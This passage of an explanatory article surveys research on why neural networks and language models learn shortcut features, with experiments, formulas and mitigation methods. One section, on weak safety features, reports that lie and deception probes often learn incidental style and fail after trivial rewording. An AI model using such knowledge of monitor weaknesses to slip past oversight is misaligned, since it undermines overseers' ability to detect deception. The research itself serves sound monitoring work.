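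They also tested the kernel account on a pretrained ResNet-18. They define a labelling's availability as its alignment with the kernel's leading eigenvectors. On Waterbirds and CelebA (photographs of celebrities), the shortcut labelling had higher availability than the correct one. But they chose the shortcut labelling by looking at the trained network's predictions, so they already knew the network learned it easily. A cleaner test used handwritten digits with a patch in the corner. Enlarging the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels raised its availability. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the eigenvalues can be a poor guide to the final weights, because moving a cluster's centre away from zero raises its eigenvalue but can lower its weight.

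### What happens to the other feature

A network that prefers one feature may still represent the other or may partly lose it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested this with pictures of shapes that varied in colour and texture. They trained probes on the internal activations of two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to recover each property.

Before training, the probes recovered colour best, then shape, then texture. Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on data in which two of these properties predicted the label perfectly. When the two were colour and shape, the trained network represented colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. When they were shape and texture, it represented shape better. In both cases, the less well represented feature was harder to recover from some layers of AlexNet than it had been before training, even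 though it predicted every label.

An easy feature can also displace a more reliable one. In a second experiment, half of a 32-bit input carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard feature, which requires computing XOR (whether two bits differ). The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. A five-layer network trained on 256 examples relied on the hard feature when the easy one was uninformative, but relied on the easy one when it matched 80% of the labels. The probes reliably recovered the hard feature only in networks that used it.

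Song, Stewart and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limits of Learning Representations with Label-Based Supervision*, explain this kind of loss as "feature competition". They measure the training signal for a new feature by how much it reduces the remaining uncertainty about the label, given the features the network already has. In information theory this is the conditional mutual information:

signal(*f*ₖ) = I(*Y*; *f*ₖ | *f*₁, …, *f*ₖ₋₁)

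These signals can't add up to more than the information in the labels. In HappyFaces, each label carries one bit if the two classes are equally common. A network that has learned to read the word already has the whole bit, so learning the expression adds no information about the label.

To test the idea, Song and colleagues put two handwritten digits side by side and trained a network to name the left-hand digit. They measured how well a classifier could name the right-hand digit from the features the network had learned. Making the left-hand digit more reliable lowered this score, even though the relation between the right-hand digit and the training label stayed the same. Across settings, the score correlated at 0.92 with the signal their formula predicts. The formula doesn't determine which of two redundant features a network learns first, so it complements availability rather than replacing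 it.

A feature that has no effect on a network's output may still be present inside the network. In a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, each input combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or truck, and each half predicted the label perfectly. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that the trained networks ignored the photograph completely, and that larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles did not change this. But the 2026 paper also reports that an analysis of the networks' top-ranked spectral components found a response to the photographs.

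### How an easy feature slows down the intended one

When the correlation is partial, learning the intended feature reduces the loss on conflict examples, so training can eventually lead the network to learn it. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studies how long that takes. The features it uses are mostly parities, which depend on whether a chosen set of input bits contains an even or odd number of ones. A parity's degree is the number of bits in the set, and gradient descent takes far longer to learn parities of higher degree. In the paper's analysis, each extra bit in the set weakens the initial training signal by a factor of roughly √*n*, where *n* is the length of the input.

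Qiu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on an unlimited supply of new examples and counted the epochs until each network's answers closely followed the intended feature. Simple unintended features generally caused the longest delays, but even one almost as complex as the intended feature caused some delay. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which training time rose sharply.

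Part of the delay has a simple explanation. Suppose the network has learned the unintended feature as well as it can, and let *r* be the mix rate. On examples where the features agree, which make up a share 1 − *r* of the data, the network already gives the right label a probability of 1 − *r*, so the remaining error is *r*. On the conflict examples, a share *r* of the data, the remaining error is 1 − *r*. The average is 2*r*(1 − *r*), compared with ½ for a network that has learned nothing. The gradient towards the intended feature therefore shrinks by a factor of

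4*r*(1 − *r*)

| Mix rate | Gradient towards the intended feature, relative to data without the correlation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 0% | 0% |

In these experiments, networks still learned the intended feature perfectly at a mix rate of 1%, given enough new examples. With a limited dataset, the delay led to worse final performance.

Learning the intended feature did not remove the unintended one. At low mix rates, Qiu and colleagues could still recover the unintended feature from the network after long training, even with regularisation. At a mix rate of about 40%, it gradually faded. As long as the network isn't fully confident in the intended feature, a small contribution from the unintended one still lowers the average loss, because it predicts the correct label most of the time. The two features also occupied largely separate groups of neurons,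 and the neurons that had learned the unintended feature mostly kept it.

But the easy feature doesn't always come first. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the parities with staircase functions, in which learning the lower-degree parts helps with the higher ones, the network learned both features at the same time. Some methods for reducing reliance on an unintended feature assume that the network learns it early, so they can fail on such data.

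*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves a stronger version of the delay for a network with two layers of weights, where the intended feature is the XOR of two bits and the unintended feature is a third bit. The unintended feature grows exponentially at first. After as many examples as the network would need to learn the XOR alone, the network's accuracy approaches 100% where the features agree and 0% where they conflict. The proof requires the mix rate to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. At a fixed mix rate, the paper gives preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the XOR but keeps the unintended feature.

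The XOR proof concerns stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random batch of examples. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) claims that small random batches favour core features in the long run, whereas using the full dataset at every step favours shortcuts. The two results may be compatible, because the XOR proof uses very large batches, which average out most of the randomness, and covers only a limited period of training.

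### How far "networks prefer simple features" holds

People often summarise these results as a simplicity bias, but the papers measure simplicity in different ways. Three studies add further measures. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the number of bits needed to describe a predictor. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, uses the length of the bit string that carries a parity feature. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) uses sensitivity, which is low when changing one bit of the input rarely changes the answer.

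| Source | A feature is simple or available if |
|---|---|
| Hermann and Lampinen | A linear probe can recover it from the untrained network |
| Hermann and colleagues | It has high amplification and little nesting |
| Qiu and colleagues | It has a low degree, as a parity or staircase function |
| Lim and colleagues | It aligns with the kernel's leading eigenvectors |
| Marty and colleagues | A predictor based on it has a short description |
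| Paren | Its parity uses a short bit string |
| *Trapped by simplicity* | It has low sensitivity |

Paren notes that there is no agreed definition of simplicity but expects the measures to correlate strongly outside specially constructed cases. The worked example is one of those constructed cases. Both features are linear and neither is simpler in any ordinary sense, but one is larger. Size matters for amplification and for the kernel but not for the degree or sensitivity of a Boolean function, so "available" describes the preference for the larger feature better than "simple" does.

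Marty and colleagues argue that the preferred feature depends on the amount of data. They model a learner as a compressor that minimises the bits needed to describe its predictor plus the bits needed to encode the *N* training labels with that predictor's help:

total cost = cost of the predictor + *N* × cost per label

A simple shortcut takes few bits to describe. If it is less accurate than the intended feature, it needs more bits to encode each label, so the learner prefers the intended feature once *N* is large enough. For instance, a rule that is right 95% of the time needs about 0.29 bits per label, while a perfect rule needs almost none. If the perfect rule took 1,000 more bits to describe, the learner would switch to it after about 3,500 examples. If the shortcut and the intended feature are completely correlated in the training data, both rules need the same number of bits per label,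 so the learner never switches.

The same reasoning implies that a simplicity bias can help. Suppose a picture contains complicated clues about where it was taken that improve predictions only at the places in the training set. A learner with little data ignores these clues because their description is too long, but one with more data uses them and then fails in new places. Marty and colleagues created both situations in images of handwritten digits, using colour as the simple shortcut and a set of watermarks as the complicated clue. They report that networks switched features in the order their theory predicts.

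Paren compared a GPT-style Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with a plain multilayer network on datasets that combined parity features of known predictivity and length. In the experiments with two features, one was always 8 bits long and 85% predictive. Given at least 80,000 examples, both architectures learned to use the better feature in every case. The preference for the easier feature in that setting was therefore due to limited data.

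The results were less favourable when one perfectly predictive feature competed with five weak ones, each 60% predictive. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted the training set almost perfectly but generally failed to use the perfect feature once it was 10 bits or longer. When the weak features had only 2 bits each, the networks failed only when the perfect feature was 14 bits long. The simplest competitors therefore did the least harm here, contrary to the general pattern that Qiu and colleagues found. The datasets differ in many ways, but it would be too strong to say that simpler shortcuts always do more damage.

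With an unlimited supply of new examples, the multilayer network did better on the same task, but the Transformer often did worse. Across the experiments, Transformers tolerated noisy labels better but had more trouble with long features. The Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and used different regularisation and a different learning rate, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

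*Trapped by simplicity* likewise finds that Transformers fail to learn some Boolean functions when the input features are noisy, and attributes this to their bias towards low sensitivity. Design choices also affect the strength of the bias. Paren cites work by Teney and colleagues in which specially designed activation functions made networks prefer complex functions.

Earlier training can also change a network's preferences. Hermann and colleagues repeated their background experiments with a ResNet-50 pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, training only its output layer. Changes to the background still affected which feature it used, but the pretraining altered how available the features were. The order that Hermann and Lampinen found (colour, then shape, then texture) applies to networks that start from random weights. Pretrained language models start with preferences from their earlier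 training.

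## Which features language models prefer, and what naming the intended one changes

An experimenter can measure a language model's preferences with the same two-by-two grid, by giving it labelled texts from the diagonal cells and then having it label conflict examples. Each answer matches one feature or the other. If *f* is the resulting classifier and *h* is one of the features, the measure is

*h*-accuracy = share of conflict examples on which *f*(*x*) = *h*(*x*)

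With two features and two labels, the two accuracies add up to 1. An accuracy of 0.9 for sentiment means the classifier followed sentiment on 90% of the conflict examples and the competing feature on the other 10%. A value of 0.5 is harder to interpret, because a model that detects neither feature and guesses gets the same score as one that has no preference.

There are three common ways to give a model the diagonal examples. Fine-tuning updates the model's weights on them. In-context learning places them in the prompt, and probing fits a linear classifier to the model's internal activations, both without changing the weights. The same model can show different preferences under each method.

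### Preferences of two GPT-3 models

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used in-context learning to test two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. Both models are now very old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

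Each prompt contained 16 examples, eight per label, with the labels written as "1" and "0" so that they gave no hint. In one prompt, the texts labelled 1 were positive film reviews and the texts labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews. The model then labelled 1,200 conflict examples, such as positive restaurant reviews. Si and colleagues repeated this with three random sets of examples and averaged the results.

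They took the original label of each dataset as the default feature and paired it with alternatives such as the length of the text, its punctuation or its source. Averaged over the alternatives, the models followed the default feature on these shares of the conflict examples:

| Default feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 45.8% | 45.9% |
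| Whether one sentence implies another | 31.9% | 66.1% |
| Yes-or-no answer to a question about a passage | 38.2% | 73.4% |

The models strongly preferred sentiment to shallow features. When the alternative was whether a review ended in an exclamation mark, both models followed sentiment at least 98% of the time. Davinci's preference was much weaker when the alternative was the review's source, film or restaurant, and it followed sentiment on only 56.1% of those examples.

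On the two tasks that involve pairs of texts, davinci mostly followed the alternatives and text-davinci-002 mostly followed the default. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. Some of the gap may also be because davinci was bad at judging whether one sentence implies another. When they replaced half of its 16 examples with conflict examples labelled by implication, it still followed implication only 53.2% of the time.

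### Four ways to point at the intended feature

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards a chosen feature in four ways. They replaced "1" and "0" with meaningful label words such as "positive" and "negative", put an instruction before the examples, added a template explanation to each example ("The review is shorter than 40 words. Therefore, the answer is 1"), or swapped half the examples for conflict examples. The table gives the average accuracy on the chosen feature without these interventions, then the change in percentage points.

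| | Towards the default: davinci | Towards the default: text-davinci-002 | Towards the alternative: davinci | Towards the alternative: text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Conflict examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

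(The columns for the default leave out sentiment, which the models already followed almost always.)

Instructions did almost nothing for davinci and sometimes made it worse. Telling it to separate government documents from telephone transcripts lowered its accuracy on that feature by 10.2 points. For text-davinci-002 they helped a lot on average, but the average hides large differences between features. Here is how often that model followed four of the alternatives:

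| Alternative feature | No help | Instruction | Label words | Explanations | Conflict examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant review | 7.6% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 73.6% | 99.3% |
| Final punctuation of a review | 0.9% | about 15% | 3.4% | 49.5% | 2.0% |
| Whether one sentence repeats the other's words | 39.2% | 35.4% | 36.1% | 42.3% | 51.9% |
| Whether a question starts with a form of "be" or "do" | 20.3% | 16.5% | 99.9% | 60.6% | 31.1% |

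When explicitly instructed to classify by punctuation, the model still followed sentiment about 85% of the time. Eight conflict examples shifted the model even less, although a learner that used the labels as evidence could have ruled out sentiment after one of them. The label words in the last row were "be" and "do", so the model could almost copy the answer from the question, which may be why they worked so well. Si and colleagues take results like these as a sign that in-context learning is partly a matter of recognising familiar tasks, so that a hint works when it helps the model recognise one. They also suspect that models have trouble recognising features like word overlap.

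In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of model size from the effect of training on human feedback. They used template sentences such as "The researcher is in the museum", which has both a human subject and an indoor location. The model saw one example of each label and an instruction that either named the relevant feature or left it out, then labelled a third sentence. When the instruction named the feature, people answered perfectly on five of the six tasks, and the two largest models with feedback training came close. Smaller models with feedback training did poorly, and so did the largest base models.

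People also favor some features by default. On the negation task ("may" versus "may not"), human participants scored 100% even when the instruction did not name the intended feature.

### A strength for each feature

Si and colleagues mostly compared one default feature per task with its alternatives. A 2026 project compared 37 text features with one another to test whether a single number per feature could predict which of two features a model learns. The features included the language of a passage (Spanish or English), formal register, emotional tone, source code, lying, sycophancy, harmful advice, and marks such as a planted random string. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 could fill all four cells of a grid. The experimenters trained once on each diagonal of each grid, for a total of 1,326 contests. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba.

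For each cell, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote passages with the required combination of features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each feature separately. Both classes drew on the same pool of topics, so a passage's topic did not predict its label. The fine-tuned model received a passage and then a question about whether it belonged to category X or Y. The main probe used the model's activations averaged over the passage.

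The experimenters scored each contest between features A and B by a margin, which is the average log-odds across the two conflict cells. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the classifier makes A's label than B's. In a contest between emotional tone and lying, the classifier labelled an emotional but truthful passage "emotional" with log-odds of 10.4, and a flat passage full of falsehoods "not emotional" with log-odds of 5.6. The margin for tone was therefore 8, or odds of about 3,000 to one.

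The experimenters then looked for a strength *s* for each feature such that

margin(A, B) ≈ *s*(A) − *s*(B)

This works like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. If tone beats lying by 8 and a third feature beats tone by 4, the third feature should beat lying by 12. Adding the same constant to every strength doesn't change the predicted margins. A least-squares fit to the measured margins gives the strengths.

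To test the formula, the experimenters left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest, and predicted the missing margin:

| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of predicted margins to measured ones (1 is perfect) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Correlation of the ranking with that of four other models | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

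The four other models were Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and two larger Qwen3 models. This comparison used 100 of the pairs. Since the models come from different developers and were trained on different text, the ranking isn't specific to one model. However, the formula applies more narrowly than these figures might suggest, because probes and fine-tuning agreed only partly when six features competed at once.

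Results were also unstable when two features were closely matched. In about 40% of these fine-tuning runs, the model gave the same label to nearly every input and so used neither feature. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model preferred.

### Why the larger feature wins in a probe

A short calculation explains most of the probe results. Measure activations from their overall average, and suppose that feature A shifts them by **a** when it is present and by −**a** when it is absent, while B shifts them by **b** or −**b**. The two training classes then have their centres at **a** + **b** and −(**a** + **b**). A strongly regularised linear probe points roughly from one centre to the other, in the direction **a** + **b**. A conflict passage with A but not B lies at **a** − **b**, so its score is

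(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**) = |**a**|² − |**b**|²

The probe relies on whichever feature shifts the activations more, just as the two-weight model in the previous section relied on the larger feature. The measured strengths agreed well with the size of the shifts, even for odd features such as text in capitals. The relation is approximate because real features don't simply add up and averaging over the passage discards word order.

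Fine-tuned models followed this rule less closely. A random string that appears once in a long passage hardly shifts the passage's average activation, but it can be a strong feature in fine-tuning, perhaps because the model can attend to that one place. The shift at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, predicted the fine-tuning ranking better (rank correlation 0.85) than the average shift over the passage (0.63). So a feature's availability depends on the training method as well as on the text.

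### Weak safety features

The language a passage is written in and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters) were among the strongest features. Both affect nearly every word. Lying, sycophancy, harmfulness and references to being an AI were among the weakest. So if a classifier is trained to monitor a model for lies, and the lies in the training set also happen to be more formal or more emotional than the true statements, the classifier will probably learn the style instead.

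Raising the intensity of the losing feature, for instance by making every sentence of a passage an outrageous falsehood, helped only a little. It moved the fine-tuned models by 3.7 nats (units of log-odds) on average and the probes by 0.22, whereas clear-cut contests often had margins of 5 to 20. It flipped 58% of the near-ties in fine-tuning, but only one of the 663 probe contests.

A small model may also be bad at recognising falsehoods, so features could be weak in these contests partly because the model lacks knowledge. Results from a larger model support this. In Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuning made all the safety features stronger than in the small model. Harmfulness gained a lot and became more competitive, but the others gained less and mostly remained weak.

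Research on deception probes supports the same conclusion. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained only on neutrally worded pairs of honest and deceptive text learn incidental properties of the data and fail after trivial changes to the text. When the training data also included versions in four styles, the probes worked on new styles, so the activations did contain usable information about deception. One type of probe in that study responded to whether the model had been given a deceptive prompt, regardless of whether the deception succeeded. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) found 8 to 15 directions in activation space on which a probe trained in one domain nearly matched a probe trained in the target domain. The search used labels from the target domain, so the result is stronger evidence that good directions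 exist than that they can be found in practice.

### When reversing the correlation changes the winner

The strength formula isn't exact, because the feature a model learns can depend on which diagonal of the grid the training examples come from. Fine-tuned models learned mood when trained on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones, but learned confidence when trained on confident, sad passages against hedged, happy ones. The formula predicts the same feature in both cases.

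Reversing the correlation also changed which feature the model preferred between sycophancy and hedging, between sycophancy and remarks in parentheses, and between argumentative structure and a planted string. This usually happened when the two features' shifts in activation space were correlated, but the preference did not change for many pairs with correlated shifts, and the experimenters found no rule that predicted when it would.

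Probes almost never did this, as expected from the calculation above. Reversing the correlation replaces **b** with −**b**, which leaves |**a**|² − |**b**|² unchanged even if the two shifts are correlated. The reversals must therefore come from something fine-tuning does beyond fitting a line to averaged activations.

### Naming the intended feature

The experimenters next replaced the neutral question with one that named a feature. For numerical density, the prompt told the model to classify each passage by how many specific figures it contained and to ignore every other property. They did this for both features in each of the 663 pairs, and compared the result with a neutral prompt of the same form. The training examples stayed completely ambiguous. (The method resembles inoculation prompting, which names an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model shows less of it afterwards.)

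Naming a feature moved the fine-tuned model towards it in the large majority of cases. Naming also usually helped when the feature had been losing, which is the case a designer cares about. Naming some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, moved the model away from them, perhaps because they had so little left to gain. A losing feature can gain several nats when named and still lose.

Naming the intended feature changed the model's final answer but had little effect on the probe. The experimenters put the instruction before the passage so that the model could take it into account while reading, but this barely changed how the model's activations represented the passage. The probe was fit to the average of those activations, so its training data were almost the same as without the instruction.

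At 27 billion parameters, naming the intended feature worked well in fine-tuning for all the safety features, including lying, which had been difficult for the small model. Naming again had less effect on the probe. A designer who can't remove a correlation from the training data therefore has a reason to fine-tune a classifier with an explicit instruction instead of training a probe, although a probe takes less compute to run.

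Extra examples worked on both kinds of classifier. When the experimenters added some conflict examples labelled by the weaker feature, the effect depended on their number, not their share of the data. Adding one whole conflict cell and testing on the other moved nearly every pair 10 to 20 nats towards the intended feature, and the classifier got the unseen cell right in 69% of cases. It failed consistently once the strengths differed by more than about 12.7 nats, mostly when the intended feature was a safety behaviour such as lying. Adding a cell also did very little against leetspeak.

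### How reliable the strength experiments are

The experimenters rate the project as slightly less rigorous than a mid-programme update from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. People designed the experiments and wrote the report, but an AI system carried out most of the work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The checks were mainly reading the AI system's write-ups, running an automated reviewer, and confirming that the code reproduced the main numbers on a sample. One experimenter thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right.

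The experimenters worry most about the generated passages, which they only spot-checked. If Claude Haiku tends to write Spanish passages with some other peculiarity, the strength assigned to Spanish includes the effect of that peculiarity. Simple versions of this problem seem unlikely, since length predicted the winner with a score of 0.53 and topic with 0.50, where 0.5 is chance. A predictor that used only word counts reached about 0.67, which the experimenters attribute to pairs such as Spanish and English that naturally differ in vocabulary.

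The finding about naming has some independent support, since instructions also changed which feature text-davinci-002 preferred. The finding that probes ignore instructions comes only from this project, though the passage activation measurements provide a plausible mechanism. The ranking is more reliable than the exact thresholds, such as 12.7 nats, because it held up across models and several ways of asking for the label.

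### Whether pretraining makes the intended feature the default

If pretraining taught models which features people usually care about, confounded data would do less harm. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the clearest evidence that pretraining can do this. They trained 12 versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the published version, which was trained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each on 20 ambiguous tasks that paired a linguistic feature with a surface feature. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the".

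The score ran from −1 for a model that always followed the surface feature to +1 for one that always followed the linguistic feature. Warstadt and colleagues excluded models that could not learn both features from unambiguous data, so a low score reflected preference rather than inability. Models with little pretraining could already represent the linguistic features but strongly preferred the surface ones. Only the version pretrained on 30 billion words preferred the linguistic features with some regularity.

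Warstadt and colleagues also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with conflict examples labelled by the linguistic feature. Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these examples to switch to the linguistic feature, and the published RoBERTa needed few or none.

More training text usually strengthened the preference for linguistic features, though not for every pair of features or every architecture. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports a competition to train language models on small corpora, used the same tasks and found mostly negative scores. But one entry with a modified architecture, ELC-BERT, had high positive scores on average, sometimes well above those of Llama 2, a much larger model.

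The GPT-3 results suggest that later training also matters, since the base model followed shallow features on tasks where the instruction-trained model followed the default. But the two models also differed in their pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of later training. In both studies, linguists or benchmark makers had chosen the "intended" features. Instruction data probably contains many examples of sentiment and implication, but far fewer that contrast sycophancy with hedging.

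Later training can also create new unintended features. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several to the training data of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published the full set. About 250 questions in that set, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, teach the model to reject false premises. In those questions, the form "When did X invent Y?" and a false premise always occurred together. The trained model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, which he did.

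Murray and colleagues retrained the model to test the cause. Removing the questions with false premises, or adding questions of the same form with true premises, reduced the wrong denials. In every version, the model still rejected more than 90% of the false premises. They also found that formal words such as "elucidate" led Tülu 3 to write code nobody had asked for. "Elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

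Commercial models from late 2025 had similar faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that 5 + 8 = 13 was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Murray and colleagues found such cases with an automated search that repeatedly refines its prompts to produce failures, so their failure rates (52% for unwarranted contradictions by Haiku 4.5, for example) don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The failures still recurred after rewording, typically in tens of percent of the new samples. The training data for these models is not public, so linking the failures to particular examples is a guess.

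Training data about one subject can also teach a model an unintended feature. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model fine-tuned on politically right-leaning financial advice from Reddit also shifted to the right on unrelated political topics. Pretraining did not prevent this, even though a competent model can presumably tell financial advice from politics.

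Some evidence also suggests that the default depends on the particular pretraining run. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* trained 278 small Transformers that differed only in their random seed. The training text described distances and other geometric relations among 5,175 cities, which appeared only as codes. Each model then learned a new task, computing the angle between two lines connecting cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from elsewhere, while every test example mixed the two groups.

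All the models had final pretraining losses within 5% of one another, and their median accuracy on new examples like those used in fine-tuning was 89%. But their accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. For most of the runs tested, changing the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than changing the pretraining seed. When the experimenters gave a similar model each city's true coordinates, its accuracy on mixed examples rose from 17% to 90%. With shuffled coordinates, it stayed at 17%.

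As with the Pythia models, a low score may reflect a lack of ability rather than a preference for another rule. Still, a developer who has measured one model's preferences can't safely assume that a retrained copy will share them. However, the stable rankings across Qwen, Llama and OLMo suggest that large differences in strength carry over.

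## Training methods that reduce reliance on the unintended feature

When a training set contains even a few conflict examples, the labels favour the intended feature. In the two-weight model from earlier, the original examples require 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1. Adding the conflict input (2, −1) with label −1 requires 2*w*₁ − *w*₂ = −1. The only weights that satisfy both equations are (0, 1), which ignore the unintended feature.

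Gradient descent may take a long time to reach that fit. Suppose conflict examples make up a share *p* of the data and the loss is the average squared error:

L = ½ [(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*w*₁ − *w*₂)² + *p*(−1 − 2*w*₁ + *w*₂)²]

When *p* is small, the model first moves close to (0.4, 0.2), the fit it reached without any conflict examples. From there, each step removes only a fraction of about 3.2*pη* of the remaining error, where *η* is the step size, so the time needed grows roughly as 1/*p*. With a step size of 0.1:

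| Share of conflict examples | Steps until the output on (2, −1) turns negative |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 15 |
| 5% | 30 |
| 1% | 147 |
| 0.1% | about 1,470 |

The first row suggests giving the conflict examples half of the total weight. The pulls towards the unintended feature then cancel, so the first step goes straight towards (0, 1).

### Why a large network may memorise the exceptions

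A larger model can fit the conflict examples without learning the intended feature, because every photograph has details that no other photograph shares. We can represent such a detail in the linear model by giving each input a third number that is 4 in the one conflict example and 0 everywhere else. The weights (0, 1, 0) still fit perfectly, but gradient descent from zero ends at (⅓, ⅓, −⅓), which has a smaller norm. These weights give the correct output, −1, on the training example (2, −1, 4). A new conflict input lacks the detail, so it is (2, −1, 0), and the model outputs +⅓, which is wrong.

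In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained image classifiers on nine small datasets with strong partial correlations. On seven of them, ordinary training reached 100% training accuracy in every group, including the rare ones, but worst-group test accuracy was between 1.0% and 42.1%.

Extra weight on the exceptions doesn't fix this by itself, but it works much better with early stopping. In the three-number model, any positive weighting of the examples leads to the same final model weights, though it changes the path training takes to reach them. If the conflict example carries half of the total example weight and the step size is 0.05, the model classifies new conflict inputs correctly for the first three steps and wrongly from the fourth onwards. A strong penalty on large model weights has a similar effect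 to early stopping, because it keeps the model near the direction of its first steps.

### Four methods for partial correlation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

minimise over θ: max over *g* of L_*g*(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and L_*g* is the average loss in group *g*, such as waterbirds on land. The algorithm keeps a weight *q*_*g* for each group. At each step it multiplies each *q*_*g* by e^(γL_*g*), rescales the group weights to add up to 1, and updates the network on the weighted loss. For example, if two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 2, one update with γ = 1 changes the weights to 13% and 87%.

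Sagawa and colleagues combined group DRO with strong regularisation and early stopping, for the reason above. They also added a term C/√*n*_*g* to each group's loss, where *n*_*g* is the group's size and C is a constant. On Waterbirds, this term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land, so the small group gets even more weight. Group DRO requires a group label for every training and validation example.

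Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries to find the exceptions without group labels. It trains an ordinary network for a few epochs and collects the set *E* of training examples that this network gets wrong. Then it trains a second network in which those examples count λ times:

L = Σ (*i* not in *E*) ℓ*ᵢ* + λ Σ (*i* in *E*) ℓ*ᵢ*

If the first network classified Waterbirds purely by background, *E* would consist of the roughly 240 conflict pictures, and λ = 19 would give them the same total weight as all the other pictures combined. Training of the first network has to stop early, because Sagawa and colleagues' network made no training errors after 300 passes, which would have left *E* empty. Developers still need a way to choose λ and the stopping point, and Liu and colleagues used group labels on the validation set.

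Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting (DFR), starts from the assumption that an ordinary network already represents the intended feature but gives it too little weight. The developers split the network into a feature extractor *h* and a final linear layer *w*. They freeze *h*, collect a small set with equal numbers from every group, and refit only the last layer:

minimise over *w*: Σ ℓ(*w* · *h*(*x*), *y*) over the balanced set

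Retraining just the last layer on a group-balanced set is fast, and only that set needs group labels. The smallest group limits the set's size. The Waterbirds training set has four groups, the smallest with 56 pictures, so it could supply at most 4 × 56 = 224 pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2022, recommend using examples that the network didn't see in its original training.

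Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a 2019 proposal by Arjovsky and colleagues, uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals. It looks for a representation Φ for which one last layer *w* is optimal in all of them at once:

minimise over Φ and *w*: Σ*ₑ* R*ₑ*(*w* ∘ Φ), where *w* must also minimise R*ₑ*(*w* ∘ Φ) in each environment *e*

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features for which the same last layer is optimal in every training environment. Suppose the environments are two regions, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the pictures from one and 80% of those from the other. For a classifier that sees only a water background, the best odds on "waterbird" are 19 to 1 in the first region and 4 to 1 in the second, so no single last layer is optimal in both. Bird type is equally reliable in both regions, so it satisfies the condition. In practice, developers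 replace the condition with a penalty on the gradient of each environment's average loss with respect to the last layer. They don't have to name the unintended feature, but its reliability must differ between environments. If the background matched in 95% of pictures from both regions, it would also satisfy the condition, and IRM would not reject it.

None of the four can separate completely correlated features using the original training data:

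| Method | Extra information it needs | What happens when the correlation is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Group labels for all training and validation examples | Only two groups contain examples, and both rules fit them |
| JTT | Usually group labels for validation | The first network's errors, if any, don't separate the features |
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels for a small balanced set | The training data can't supply a balanced set |
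| IRM | The environment of each example | Both features are perfectly reliable in every environment |

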